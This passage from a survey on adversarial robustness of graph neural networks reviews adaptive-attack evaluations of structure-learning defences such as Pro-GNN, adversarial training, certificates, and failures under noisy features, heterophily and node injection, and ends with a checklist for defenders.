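To summarise robustness over many budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of changed links and measure the area between this curve and the accuracy of a feature-only network. They call the result the relative area under the curve, or RAUC:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{feat}\big)\,db$$

In this formula, $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{feat}$ is the accuracy of the feature-only network, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve drops to that level. Beyond $b_0$, a defender would get higher accuracy by discarding the graph, so the score excludes larger budgets. Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the area so that the feature-only network scores 0 per cent and a model that is always right scores 100 per cent.

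Suppose the feature-only network is 60 per cent accurate and the largest budget is 15 per cent of links. A model that starts at 84 per cent accuracy and loses two points for every per cent of links changed falls to the baseline at a budget of 12 per cent. The area between its accuracy curve and the baseline is $\tfrac12\times24\times12=144$, compared with $40\times15=600$ for a perfect model, so its score is 24 per cent. A second model that starts at 72 per cent and loses half a point for every per cent of links changed scores 21 per cent, but it is more accurate than the first at every budget above 8 per cent. A defender who expects a heavy attack might therefore prefer the second model despite its lower score.

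For targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the whole area under the curve, because these attacks misled almost every target within the largest budget.

### How much robustness remained

The adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40 per cent on average compared with the non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85 per cent of cases. The 40 per cent is a relative drop in area, not a loss of 40 points of accuracy. In the example, the first model's score would drop from 24 to 14.4 per cent, as it would if accuracy fell in a straight line and reached the baseline at a budget of 7.2 per cent instead of 12.

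Under the strongest global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about the same. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. The results also depended on the dataset. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but was weaker on Cora-ML.

These scores are still upper bounds for both the GCN and the defences. The GCN's bound is probably tighter, because researchers have spent years developing attacks on it. Better attacks on the defences could make the comparison even less favourable to them.

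GCN-SVD did worst, with accuracy on Cora-ML below 24 per cent after a global attack changed 2 per cent of the links. In the Pro-GNN experiments, it had scored 78.4 per cent on Cora after Metattack changed 5 per cent. The damaging links joined well-connected papers near the centre of the graph, and such links fit the large patterns that a low-rank approximation keeps. Entezari and colleagues had themselves tried an adaptive attack on GCN-SVD and found much less damage, so an adaptive attack can still be too weak to reveal how vulnerable a defence is.

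Attacks on other defences also adapted to the criteria each defence uses. Successful attacks on GNNGuard, which compares representations, joined nodes with very similar features and deleted more links than usual. Against GCN-Jaccard, the false links joined papers with at least some words in common, but they connected papers from different classes as often as the links chosen against an undefended GCN. A few shared words are therefore poor evidence that two papers belong to the same class.

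The argument for low-rank defences draws on observations by Entezari et al. and Jin et al. that attacks mainly affect the small singular values or raise the rank. Mujkanovic et al. found that effective attacks can also change the large singular values, even when the target is an undefended GCN. Pro-GNN's nuclear norm helps least against such changes, because it subtracts the same amount from every singular value and so barely alters the largest ones.

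They also tested a filter on a larger graph, ogbn-arxiv. The filter deletes links between nodes whose features have low cosine similarity. In a single run, it helped somewhat against a non-adaptive attack but did slightly worse than the undefended GCN against an adaptive one.

### Pro-GNN's results

Mujkanovic and colleagues show Pro-GNN's scores only in charts. They single out only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC for keeping some robustness, so Pro-GNN appears to have been at most marginally better than the tuned GCN.

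Pro-GNN was harder to attack than the simpler filters. A first working attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for GCN-SVD, while Pro-GNN needed several adjustments at once. At first, the altered graphs misled Pro-GNN only if training started from the same random values as in the attacker's own run, which a less persistent tester could have mistaken for robustness. This dependence on the starting values largely disappeared when Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for changes that worked across several training runs.

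Graphs altered to mislead Pro-GNN also did considerable damage to other models. For poisoning, the more damaging of the graphs made for Pro-GNN and those made for RGCN was nearly as effective as the strongest transferred attack in all cases. This may be because false links that survive Pro-GNN's penalties on rank, features and sparsity are likely to survive defences that use only one of these criteria. Even so, an attack made for the target model itself was the most effective in 15 of 16 comparisons.

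Because the altered graphs transfer so well, Mujkanovic and colleagues published them as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust in the worst case, but passing proves much less. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that GCN-SVD would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made specifically for it. *GPromptShield* (2026), which presents a defence for adapting pre-trained GNNs to new tasks, uses about 2,700 of the graphs.

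Pro-GNN was the only one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked that learns the graph jointly with the classifier. The survey of 49 defences also covered LRGNN and VGCN, but they attacked neither. Their results are therefore strong evidence against Pro-GNN's original claims but only indirect evidence about methods that represent the graph differently. Both main datasets were small citation networks with high homophily.

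### Other structure learners and newer defences

IDGL, SUBLIME and STABLE appear to have no published adaptive tests. Liu and colleagues tested SUBLIME by changing links at random, and the large leads of SUBLIME and STABLE in the benchmarks came in tests against Metattack. Those leads may reflect real robustness, but GCN-SVD also beat the GCN in some of the Metattack tests and failed almost completely against an informed attacker.

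Later structure learners have mostly followed the same practice. *GaGSL* (2024) attacked the graphs first and then trained Pro-GNN, IDGL and other methods on the altered versions. *ASGNN* (2022) reports that its method improved on the GCN by over 30 per cent on Cora-ML when Metattack had changed 20 per cent of the links. GCN-Jaccard did slightly better than ASGNN on that dataset at perturbation rates of 15 to 25 per cent. Since GCN-Jaccard gave little protection against adaptive attacks, ASGNN's similar score under Metattack is little evidence of how well it would withstand them.

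Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, ran adaptive attacks on trained models, targeting one node at a time. They tested two defences in addition to several that Mujkanovic and colleagues had studied. Only SoftMedian, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were clearly more robust than the GCN. All three change how a node combines its neighbours' features instead of learning a separate graph. As the number of changed links grew, they too became less accurate than a network that uses only node features.

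Hou and colleagues explain this by how strongly each neighbour pulls a node's representation towards its own. In a GCN, the pull grows with the difference between the two nodes, so a very different false neighbour has a large effect. In the three better defences the pull has the same strength at any distance. This limits the effect of one false link, but many false links still add up. Hou and colleagues propose a penalty on the distance $y$ between linked nodes that levels off:

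$$\rho(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}&\text{if }y<\gamma\\[4pt]\dfrac{\gamma}{2}&\text{if }y\ge\gamma\end{cases}$$

The pull is the slope of this penalty, $1-y/\gamma$, which drops to zero at distance $\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has a pull of 0.75 and one at distance 3 has none. Hou and colleagues report much better robustness with this method, but it is still vulnerable to false neighbours that resemble the target.

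### When links change after training

Evasion attacks are a particular problem for Pro-GNN, LDS and VGCN because their learned graphs consist of numbers fitted to one input graph. If the links change after training, the defender can keep the old learned graph, which ignores the attacker's changes but also every genuine new link. Relearning the graph from the changed input brings it up to date but turns the evasion attack into a poisoning attack. IDGL can recompute its similarities without retraining, but it still mixes them with the altered input graph.

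Keeping the old graph can also make a model look perfectly robust. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* for the usual setting, in which the training graph already contains the test nodes. Any GNN can store the clean graph during training and use it at test time, whatever graph it is given. Its predictions then never change, so its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy. If it has the lowest possible clean error, it also has the lowest possible error under attack. But such a model can't respond to real changes in the graph either, and those changes are why attacks after training are a concern.

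A model can also memorise the clean graph less directly. Earlier work on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs, often combined it with self-training. In self-training, one model uses the clean graph to predict labels for all the unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes, and a second model trains on these predictions. Information about the clean graph therefore leaks into the second model. Gosch and colleagues found that self-training accounted for most of the reported robustness, and that adversarial training without it could even do harm. With a more flexible model, they got almost constant accuracy on Cora under severe attacks, because the model had learned to match each node's features to its predicted label.

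Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran their evasion tests with the test nodes present in the graph during training. Memorisation would make the defences look stronger, so it can't explain why they did so badly.

### Adversarial training with learnable diffusion

Gosch and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and adding them only for evaluation. In this setting, they present adversarial training as a defence in its own right:

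$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A'\in\mathcal B(A)}\ \mathcal L_{task}(\theta,A',X,Y)$$

Each training step first attacks the current model and then improves it on the attacked graph. The classifier has to be able to adjust how much it relies on links, which a GCN can do only to a limited extent. Gosch and colleagues therefore mainly use GPRGNN, a model with learnable diffusion:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^k H\Big)$$

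$H$ holds class scores that a small network computes from each node's own features. The trainable number $\gamma_k$ weights information that has travelled $k$ steps along the links. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model ignores the graph. The sum $\sum_k\gamma_k\hat A^k$ is a kind of learned graph, with 11 parameters instead of Pro-GNN's millions. It can reduce the influence of all links or of distant nodes, but it can't single out one false link.

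The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three splits. The attacks were adaptive, changed up to 25 per cent of the links around the test nodes, and could change at most half of any one node's links:

| Dataset | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, ordinary training, attacked | GPRGNN, adversarial training, clean | GPRGNN, adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
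| Cora | 79.9 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 45.3 | 50.8 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 15.8 | 28.4 | 37.8 | 33.8 |

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy by half a point or less on Cora-ML and Citeseer and by about two points on Squirrel, a heterophilous graph. It raised clean accuracy slightly on Cora and Pubmed. Both GPRGNN and adversarial training contributed to accuracy under attack. On Citeseer, a GCN with adversarial training reached 56.2 per cent under attack and GPRGNN with ordinary training reached 50.8, while GPRGNN with adversarial training reached 70.1.

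The table has no feature-only baseline. In other experiments with 20 labels per class, feature-only classifiers scored 71 to 73 per cent on Pubmed and 55 to 61 on Cora. The splits differ, but the links seem to have added little on Pubmed under this attack and a lot on Cora. On ogbn-arxiv, an attacker needed twice as many changes to push an adversarially trained model below a feature-only network as to do the same to an ordinarily trained model. Training on ogbn-arxiv took less than 20 GB of memory, so the method scales better than most structure learners.

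The choice of training attack also matters. When Gosch and colleagues removed the training attack's limit on changes per node, GPRGNN trained on a small social network learned to ignore the graph almost entirely, so it was very robust to false links but hardly used the true ones.

Adversarial training assumes that the defender has a clean graph to train on. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that if an attacker has already poisoned that graph, training the model to give stable answers around it could reinforce the attack. Pro-GNN and similar methods are designed for graphs that are already poisoned, so the two approaches only partly overlap in purpose. Gosch and colleagues did not compare their method with a structure learner.

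### Guarantees

A certificate proves a lower bound on robustness, so no future attack can overturn it. Gosch and colleagues computed certificates with sparse smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes the majority vote. In each copy, every existing link has a 60 per cent chance of being removed, and every missing link has a 1 per cent chance of being added. If the majority is large enough, changing a few links in the original graph can't reverse it. They set the guarantee's statistical confidence at 95 per cent.

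Certified accuracy counts only nodes for which the vote is both correct and guaranteed. On Citeseer, in per cent, it was:

| Model | No changes | 3 links added | 5 links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| SoftMedian | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |

The GCN does badly even without an attack because the random copies are noisy. In a graph of 2,110 papers, adding each missing link with a probability of 1 per cent creates about 22,000 new links, six times as many as the real graph has. The certified budgets are also tiny compared with an attack at a perturbation rate of 5 per cent, which would change about 180 links. The certificates cover only changes made after training.

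No certificate of this kind seems to exist for a jointly learned graph. Sparse smoothing works with any classifier in principle, but Gosch and colleagues used 100,000 random copies, and Pro-GNN would have to learn a new graph for each one. Jia and colleagues measured two hours for Pro-GNN on Pubmed, and at that rate the 100,000 copies would take almost 23 years. A graph learned from features alone, as in the main versions of SLAPS, has a much simpler guarantee, because no change to the links can affect it.

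### Worst-case or likely attackers

The adaptive tests assume an attacker who knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that real attackers are unlikely to know all this, and that non-adaptive attacks therefore remain relevant to security. Pro-GNN's lead over the GCN under Metattack is still evidence of how it performs against an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use. Mujkanovic and colleagues favour worst-case testing because a model that survives the strongest known attacks has fewer weaknesses for other attackers to exploit. They also argue that inventors of a defence should have to show that it works.

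Gosch and colleagues object to the attacker's power more than to its knowledge. Global attacks usually limit only the total number of changes, and most nodes that these attacks misled had received more changes than they had links. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations, its old class may no longer be correct. Capping the changes at half of each node's links weakened the attacks, but only slightly at low budgets. With a 10 per cent budget on Cora-ML, the GCN scored 59.2 per cent with the cap and 57.4 without it, and with a 25 per cent budget it scored 48.5 and 38.0.

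Another approach is to measure expected robustness, which depends on the typical effect of an allowed change instead of the worst one. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) links this quantity theoretically to how close a GNN's weight matrices are to orthonormal, meaning that their columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The thesis uses this result to build a GCN variant that resists attacks on node features. Expected robustness suits accidental errors and careless attackers, but it can be very misleading about deliberate attacks. In the Nettack experiments, well-chosen changes did far more damage than the same number of links to random nodes of other classes.

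An attacker may not need to know which model the defender uses. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, study a GCN without the ReLU and derive the change to the features that shifts its output most. The size of this change at each node depends only on the graph and is proportional to the square root of the node's degree, counting its link to itself, while the direction depends only on the model's weights. On graphs with continuous features, attacks computed from a GCN kept 97 to 104 per cent of their effect when used against four other kinds of GNN.

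The result is exact only for the simplified model. Mafi and colleagues state that it also bounds the damage to a GCN with the ReLU, but this doesn't hold in general. A counterexample is one unlinked node with a single feature and the weights $W_0=(1,-1)$ and $W_1=(1,1)^\top$. The weights multiply to zero, so the feature has no effect without the ReLU, but with it, changing the feature from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. The theory also assumes that the links are fixed, so an analysis of Pro-GNN or IDGL would have to describe how the learned graph changes under attack.

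## When node features or the homophily assumption mislead the learner

A defence that treats the input graph as unreliable needs other evidence to assess links, usually node features and assumptions about what clean graphs look like. If that evidence is wrong, the defence can fail even when the attacker knows nothing about it or when there is no attacker.

Jin and colleagues designed Pro-GNN for a poisoned adjacency matrix and an untouched feature matrix, as their problem definition states. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) also assumes that the attacker changes only the links, in this case after training. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that only one of the seven defences it attacked came with any discussion of altered features.

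### What one edited node can do

Suppose papers 1 and 2 belong to one class and paper 3 to another, and each contains ten words. Papers 1 and 2 share six words and have a true link. Paper 3 shares no words with the other two, and an attacker has added a false link between papers 1 and 3. The attacker then edits paper 1, replacing five of the words it shares with paper 2 by five words from paper 3. The Pro-GNN row uses the simplified formula for single entries, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.1$:

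| | True link, before | True link, after | False link, before | False link, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ | 8 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| Pro-GNN weight | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

On every measure, the false link now looks more genuine than the true one. Before the edit, GCN-Jaccard would have deleted the false link because its similarity was zero, but now it keeps the link. IDGL, with plain cosine similarity and a threshold of 0.3, would drop the true link from its learned graph and create the false one, even if the attacker had not changed the input graph. Pro-GNN is slightly harder to attack because its smoothness term can only lower weights, so the attacker also has to insert the false link.

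Editing a node's features also affects its similarity to every other node. In Cora, changing one paper's words can alter 2,707 similarities, whereas inserting a link alters one entry of the adjacency matrix.

### Noisy features

Random feature noise weakens true and false links alike. If each of $f$ features receives independent noise with variance $s^2$, the expected squared distance between any two nodes grows by $2fs^2$. With Cora's 1,433 features and a standard deviation of 0.1, the increase is about 29. At $\lambda=0.1$, this would take another 0.72 off every link in the single-entry formula, enough to delete both links in the example. Noise therefore pushes Pro-GNN towards an empty graph and a classifier that relies only on the features, which the noise has made less reliable.

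*GaGSL* tested structure learners with Gaussian noise of this kind, scaled to the average of the nodes' largest feature values. It reports that its own method withstood changes to links and changes to features, but it tested the two separately. An attacker who can change both could use the feature edits to hide the inserted links. In the tests with random link changes, IDGL was less robust than a plain GCN on one dataset, Cancer. *GaGSL* suggests that unbalanced labels or outliers may have kept IDGL from learning the right graph.

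The links can also compensate for bad features. In *Structure-Preserving Graph Representation Learning* (2022), a method that combines the input graph with a graph built from features was the most accurate in most tests with Gaussian noise in the features. The noise corrupted the feature graph too, and the paper attributes the method's robustness to information from the input graph. However, that graph was clean, which a defender against tampered links can't assume.

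Features matter to any model that computes link weights from them. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (2025) compared GNNs with probabilistic models of networks after randomising the features of half the nodes and then all of them. The GNNs' accuracy, measured by AUC, fell more. GAT, a GNN that learns how much attention to give each neighbour, was especially sensitive, possibly because noisy features distorted its attention scores. The comparison did not include structure learners, but IDGL also sets link weights by comparing nodes. In the GSLB benchmark, most structure learners coped well when randomly chosen features were set to zero, so the amount and type of noise matter.

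One possible repair is to clean the features before linking similar nodes. *GARNET* proposes keeping only the largest patterns in the feature matrix, on the theory that adversarial changes are mostly in the smaller ones. GCN-SVD applied the same idea to links and failed badly against attacks designed for it, so this repair would also need testing against attacks designed to defeat it.

### Graphs without features

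Polblogs has no features, so Jin and colleagues used an identity matrix in their place, which gives each node a single 1 in a column of its own. Any two nodes are then equally different, and feature similarity carries no information about their link. Pro-GNN's degree-scaled smoothness term becomes

$$\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2=\frac1{d_i}+\frac1{d_j}$$

for each pair. A link between two blogs with two links each would cost 1, and one between two blogs with 20 links each would cost 0.1. Keeping the term would mean penalising links because their ends have few neighbours, which is no sign of tampering.

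Jin and colleagues dropped the term. Without it, Pro-GNN lost 23 points of accuracy between perturbation rates of 15 and 25 per cent.

Another option is to describe each node by its position in the graph. Zhang and Zitnik used graphlet degree vectors for this in GNNGuard, which count how often a node occupies each position in small patterns such as triangles and stars. They tested it on an artificial graph of 1,000 nodes, made of cycles with small house shapes attached, in which a node's class is its structural role. Nettack cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.4 to 38.5 per cent. GNNGuard raised it to 71.5 per cent and GCN-SVD to 59.5. GCN-Jaccard was not applicable.

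The test suits the method unusually well, because the vectors measure almost exactly what defines the classes. But on a network like Polblogs, two blogs in similar positions may support different parties. The vectors also depend on links, so they include the attacker's changes if the defender computes them from the attacked graph.

### When true links join different classes

Even accurate features can mislead the learner if the true links tend to join dissimilar nodes. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 belong to class A and have the feature value +1, while nodes 3 and 4 belong to class B and have −1. The true links are 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4, all of which join nodes of different classes. An attacker adds a link between nodes 1 and 2.

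The squared feature distance is 4 for each of the four true links and 0 for the attacker's false link. With $\alpha=0.2$, the formula for single entries gives each true link a weight of $0.9-\lambda$ and the false link a weight of 0.9. At $\lambda=0.9$, the true links disappear and only the false link remains.

Losing the true links does no harm in this example because the features still give the right classes. It would do harm with weaker features, because the true links were informative. On the clean graph, a model that averages once over each node and its neighbours gets −0.33 for class A and +0.33 for class B, which separates the classes perfectly. The false link joins two nodes of the same class, but it still moves the average for nodes 1 and 2 to 0.

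Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out when such links are harmful. They studied one change to the links of a target node in a two-layer GNN without the ReLU, in an idealised graph where nodes near the target have the same number of links. If the graph is homophilous, only changes that lower homophily can hurt the target, though some of these changes do no damage.

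In a heterophilous graph the answer depends on the number of links. Let the target have $d$ links, the node at the other end of the changed link have $d_a$, and the graph have $C$ classes. If $d\le C-2$, only changes that increase heterophily hurt. For larger $d$, the same is true as long as

$$d_a<\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

With five classes and a target with ten links, the limit is 6.9, so a false neighbour with six or fewer links does damage only if it comes from another class. If the false neighbour has 20 links and fewer than about 8 per cent of the graph's links join nodes of the same class, it does damage if it comes from the target's own class instead. Such a neighbour has already averaged the features of many nodes from other classes, so it mostly passes on those features.

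When Zhu and colleagues used Nettack to change one link per target on two heterophilous graphs, nearly all the false neighbours it added had one or two links and none had more than five. Every effective change added a link between nodes that a GCN assigned to different classes. However, only 50 per cent of these links on FB100, a Facebook network, and 65 per cent on Snap, a patent network, joined nodes whose true classes differed. A filter that removed every link between nodes of different true classes would therefore have missed half of the harmful links on FB100.

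### Defences on heterophilous graphs

Zhu and colleagues then ran Nettack as a poisoning attack with as many changes as each target had links. They chose the targets at random, 60 in each of three sets. GraphSAGE, a GNN that processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, appears both alone and with GCN-SVD's low-rank filter. The accuracies on the attacked targets, in per cent, were:

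| Dataset | Homophily | Feature-only | GCN | GNNGuard | Pro-GNN | GraphSAGE | GraphSAGE, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.80 | 64.4 | 18.3 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 70.6 | 20.6 | 59.4 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 67.8 |
| FB100 | 0.53 | 57.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 60.0 |
| Snap | 0.13 | 30.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

GNNGuard's results are the clearest sign that heterophily matters. It kept most of its accuracy on the citation networks, but on FB100 its accuracy fell to 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected by chance with two classes. Pro-GNN did better than GNNGuard on both heterophilous graphs, perhaps because feature similarity is only one of its criteria. But it was well below the feature-only baseline on all four datasets, including the two homophilous ones, so heterophily can't fully explain its poor results. On FB100 and Snap, Pro-GNN was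 less accurate than that baseline on the same targets even before the attack, with accuracies of 0.511 and 0.272.

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to give a node's own features a separate weight. In its simplest form, a layer computes

$$\big((1-a)\bar A+aI\big)XW$$

where $\bar A$ averages over the neighbours without the node itself, and $a$ is the weight of the node's own features. In the earlier toy case, a node at +1 with three true neighbours at +1 and five false ones at −1 ended up in the wrong class. With $a=0.5$ the result is $0.5-0.125=0.375$, which gives the right one. The layer needs no judgement about which links are false. Zhu and colleagues prove that a large enough $a$ reduces the damage from a harmful change, but only if the graph is more homophilous than chance.

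With separate processing alone, GraphSAGE performed far below the feature-only baseline. With the low-rank filter added, it beat that baseline on Cora and slightly on FB100. On Citeseer and Snap, the baseline still beat every GNN tested. These attacks were not adapted to the filter, which is a known weak point.

### Learning which classes link to which

Some methods learn how classes link to each other instead of assuming that nodes mostly link to others of their own class. CPGNN is a classifier that learns a table of how strongly each class tends to link to each other class. Zhu and colleagues tested it on graphs in which Metattack had changed 20 per cent of the links. CPGNN scored 74.6 per cent on Cora, 61.6 on FB100 and 26.8 on Snap, compared with 64.6, 56.6 and 26.3 for the feature-only baseline and 45.1, 53.4 and 24.8 for Pro-GNN.

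*Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Graphs with Heterophily* (2026) combines such a table with structure learning, for graphs with several types of nodes or links. Its method, HGUL, builds a nearest-neighbour graph, filters out noisy links and learns how the classes relate. The paper describes robust learning for this kind of graph as largely unexplored.

In *Robust Graph Structure Learning under Heterophily*, Xie, Kang and Chen (2024) first apply a high-pass filter, which makes each node more distinct from its neighbours. They then learn a graph from the filtered features, using a norm that adapts to different levels of noise, and report good classification and clustering results on heterophilous graphs. In the four-node example, subtracting half of the neighbours' average from each node's value would change ±1 to ±1.5 on the clean graph. With the false link, nodes 1 and 2 would get only 1.17,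 because the filter uses the input graph.

The direction of a link can also carry information, which Pro-GNN discards by making the learned graph symmetric. In *Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk*, Zhuo, Yu and Tan (2021) compared a GCN's accuracy with and without link directions on web-page networks in which most links run one way. Removing the directions lowered accuracy from 61.1 to 52.0 per cent on Texas but raised it from 63.8 to 68.0 per cent on Chameleon. Their model learns how much weight to give the directed and undirected versions of the graph, and adds links between nodes with similar features.

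### Nodes with few links

Average accuracy can hide weak protection for some nodes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, compared accuracy for all test nodes with accuracy for those with at most five links, after Metattack had added false links at a rate of 25 per cent. De2GNN is their own method:

| Dataset | Test nodes | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | De2GNN |
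|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | all | 45.7 | 72.3 | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| Cora | up to 5 links | 44.0 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| Citeseer | all | 49.9 | 70.2 | 62.7 | 71.7 |
| Citeseer | up to 5 links | 47.8 | 69.3 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Pubmed | all | 56.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Pubmed | up to 5 links | 57.9 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 84.9 |

The gaps look small partly because the first group includes the second. If 80 per cent of the nodes have at most five links, a gap of 2.5 points, as for GCN-SVD on Citeseer, means that the method is about 12 points less accurate on these nodes than on the rest. On Pubmed, however, the gap disappears or reverses for three of the four methods. The attack also did not always widen the gap. GCN-Jaccard's gap on Citeseer fell from 1.2 points on the clean graph to 1.0 under attack.

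De2GNN first deletes links between dissimilar nodes and trains a GNN on the remaining graph. If that GNN confidently classifies a node that has few links, De2GNN links the node to those the GNN most confidently places in the same class. A second graph links nodes with similar features, and the final classifier weights the two graphs separately for each node.

On Cora's poorly connected nodes, accuracy fell from 74.9 to 74.8 per cent without the feature graph, to 71.8 without the added links, and to 62.7 without the deletion step. So the method depends mainly on feature similarity, which makes it vulnerable to misleading features, and wrong predictions can lead it to add wrong links. Fang and colleagues found that adding fewer links per node worked slightly better.

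They didn't test a joint structure learner, but Pro-GNN's smoothness term gives a reason to expect that it treats nodes with few links differently from nodes with many. For two nodes with $d$ links each, the term divides the squared difference between their features by $d$. It penalises the same difference five times as heavily between nodes with two links as between nodes with ten, and losing a link does more harm to a node with two. The targeted tests of Pro-GNN can't show whether this matters, because Jin and colleagues targeted only nodes with more than ten links. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* used the same rule.

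### New nodes with chosen features

An attacker may be unable to edit existing accounts but free to open new ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes such node injection attacks as practical and easier to scale than changing existing links, because each fake node needs very few links. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker added one node with one link after training and optimised it for each target. This misled the model on 100, 98.6 and 95.0 per cent of the nodes in three public datasets. On the main part of Cora, one extra link would amount to a perturbation rate of 0.02 per cent.

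No one appears to have published a test of a structure learner against injected nodes, but the paper example suggests how a learner could fail. Suppose the attacker adds a paper that contains all ten of paper 1's original words, plus ten words typical of another class. Its cosine similarity to paper 1 is 0.71, higher than the 0.60 of the true neighbour, paper 2. IDGL would therefore favour the fake neighbour, which also brings in ten misleading words. Pro-GNN and LDS would have to learn the graph again with the fake node in it.

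A trained feature-only classifier is safe from fake nodes because it ignores their links. But if the attacker can also give fake nodes labels that enter the training set, as in one attack the survey covers, that classifier is at risk too.

### What to check before using a structure learner

1. Find out who can write the features. If users can edit their own profiles, test the defence with edited features and inserted links together, since five replaced words were enough to reverse the ranking of two links in the example.
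2. Train a feature-only classifier and measure its validation accuracy. If it is close to guessing, as on Polblogs, similarity between features can't identify false links. If it matches the structure learner, as it often did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the learned graph adds nothing.
3. Compare homophily among labelled nodes with the level expected by chance. With Cora's 140 labels, only about 15 links join two labelled papers, so the estimate is rough. A low value can also mean that someone has attacked a homophilous graph, so an older copy of the graph or knowledge of how its links arise is better evidence.
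4. Break validation accuracy down by number of links, with nodes that have five or fewer as a separate group. Citeseer shows how much an average can hide.
5. Check whether strangers can add nodes. If they can, inject some with features copied from likely targets, because good results against changed links are no evidence about this attack.
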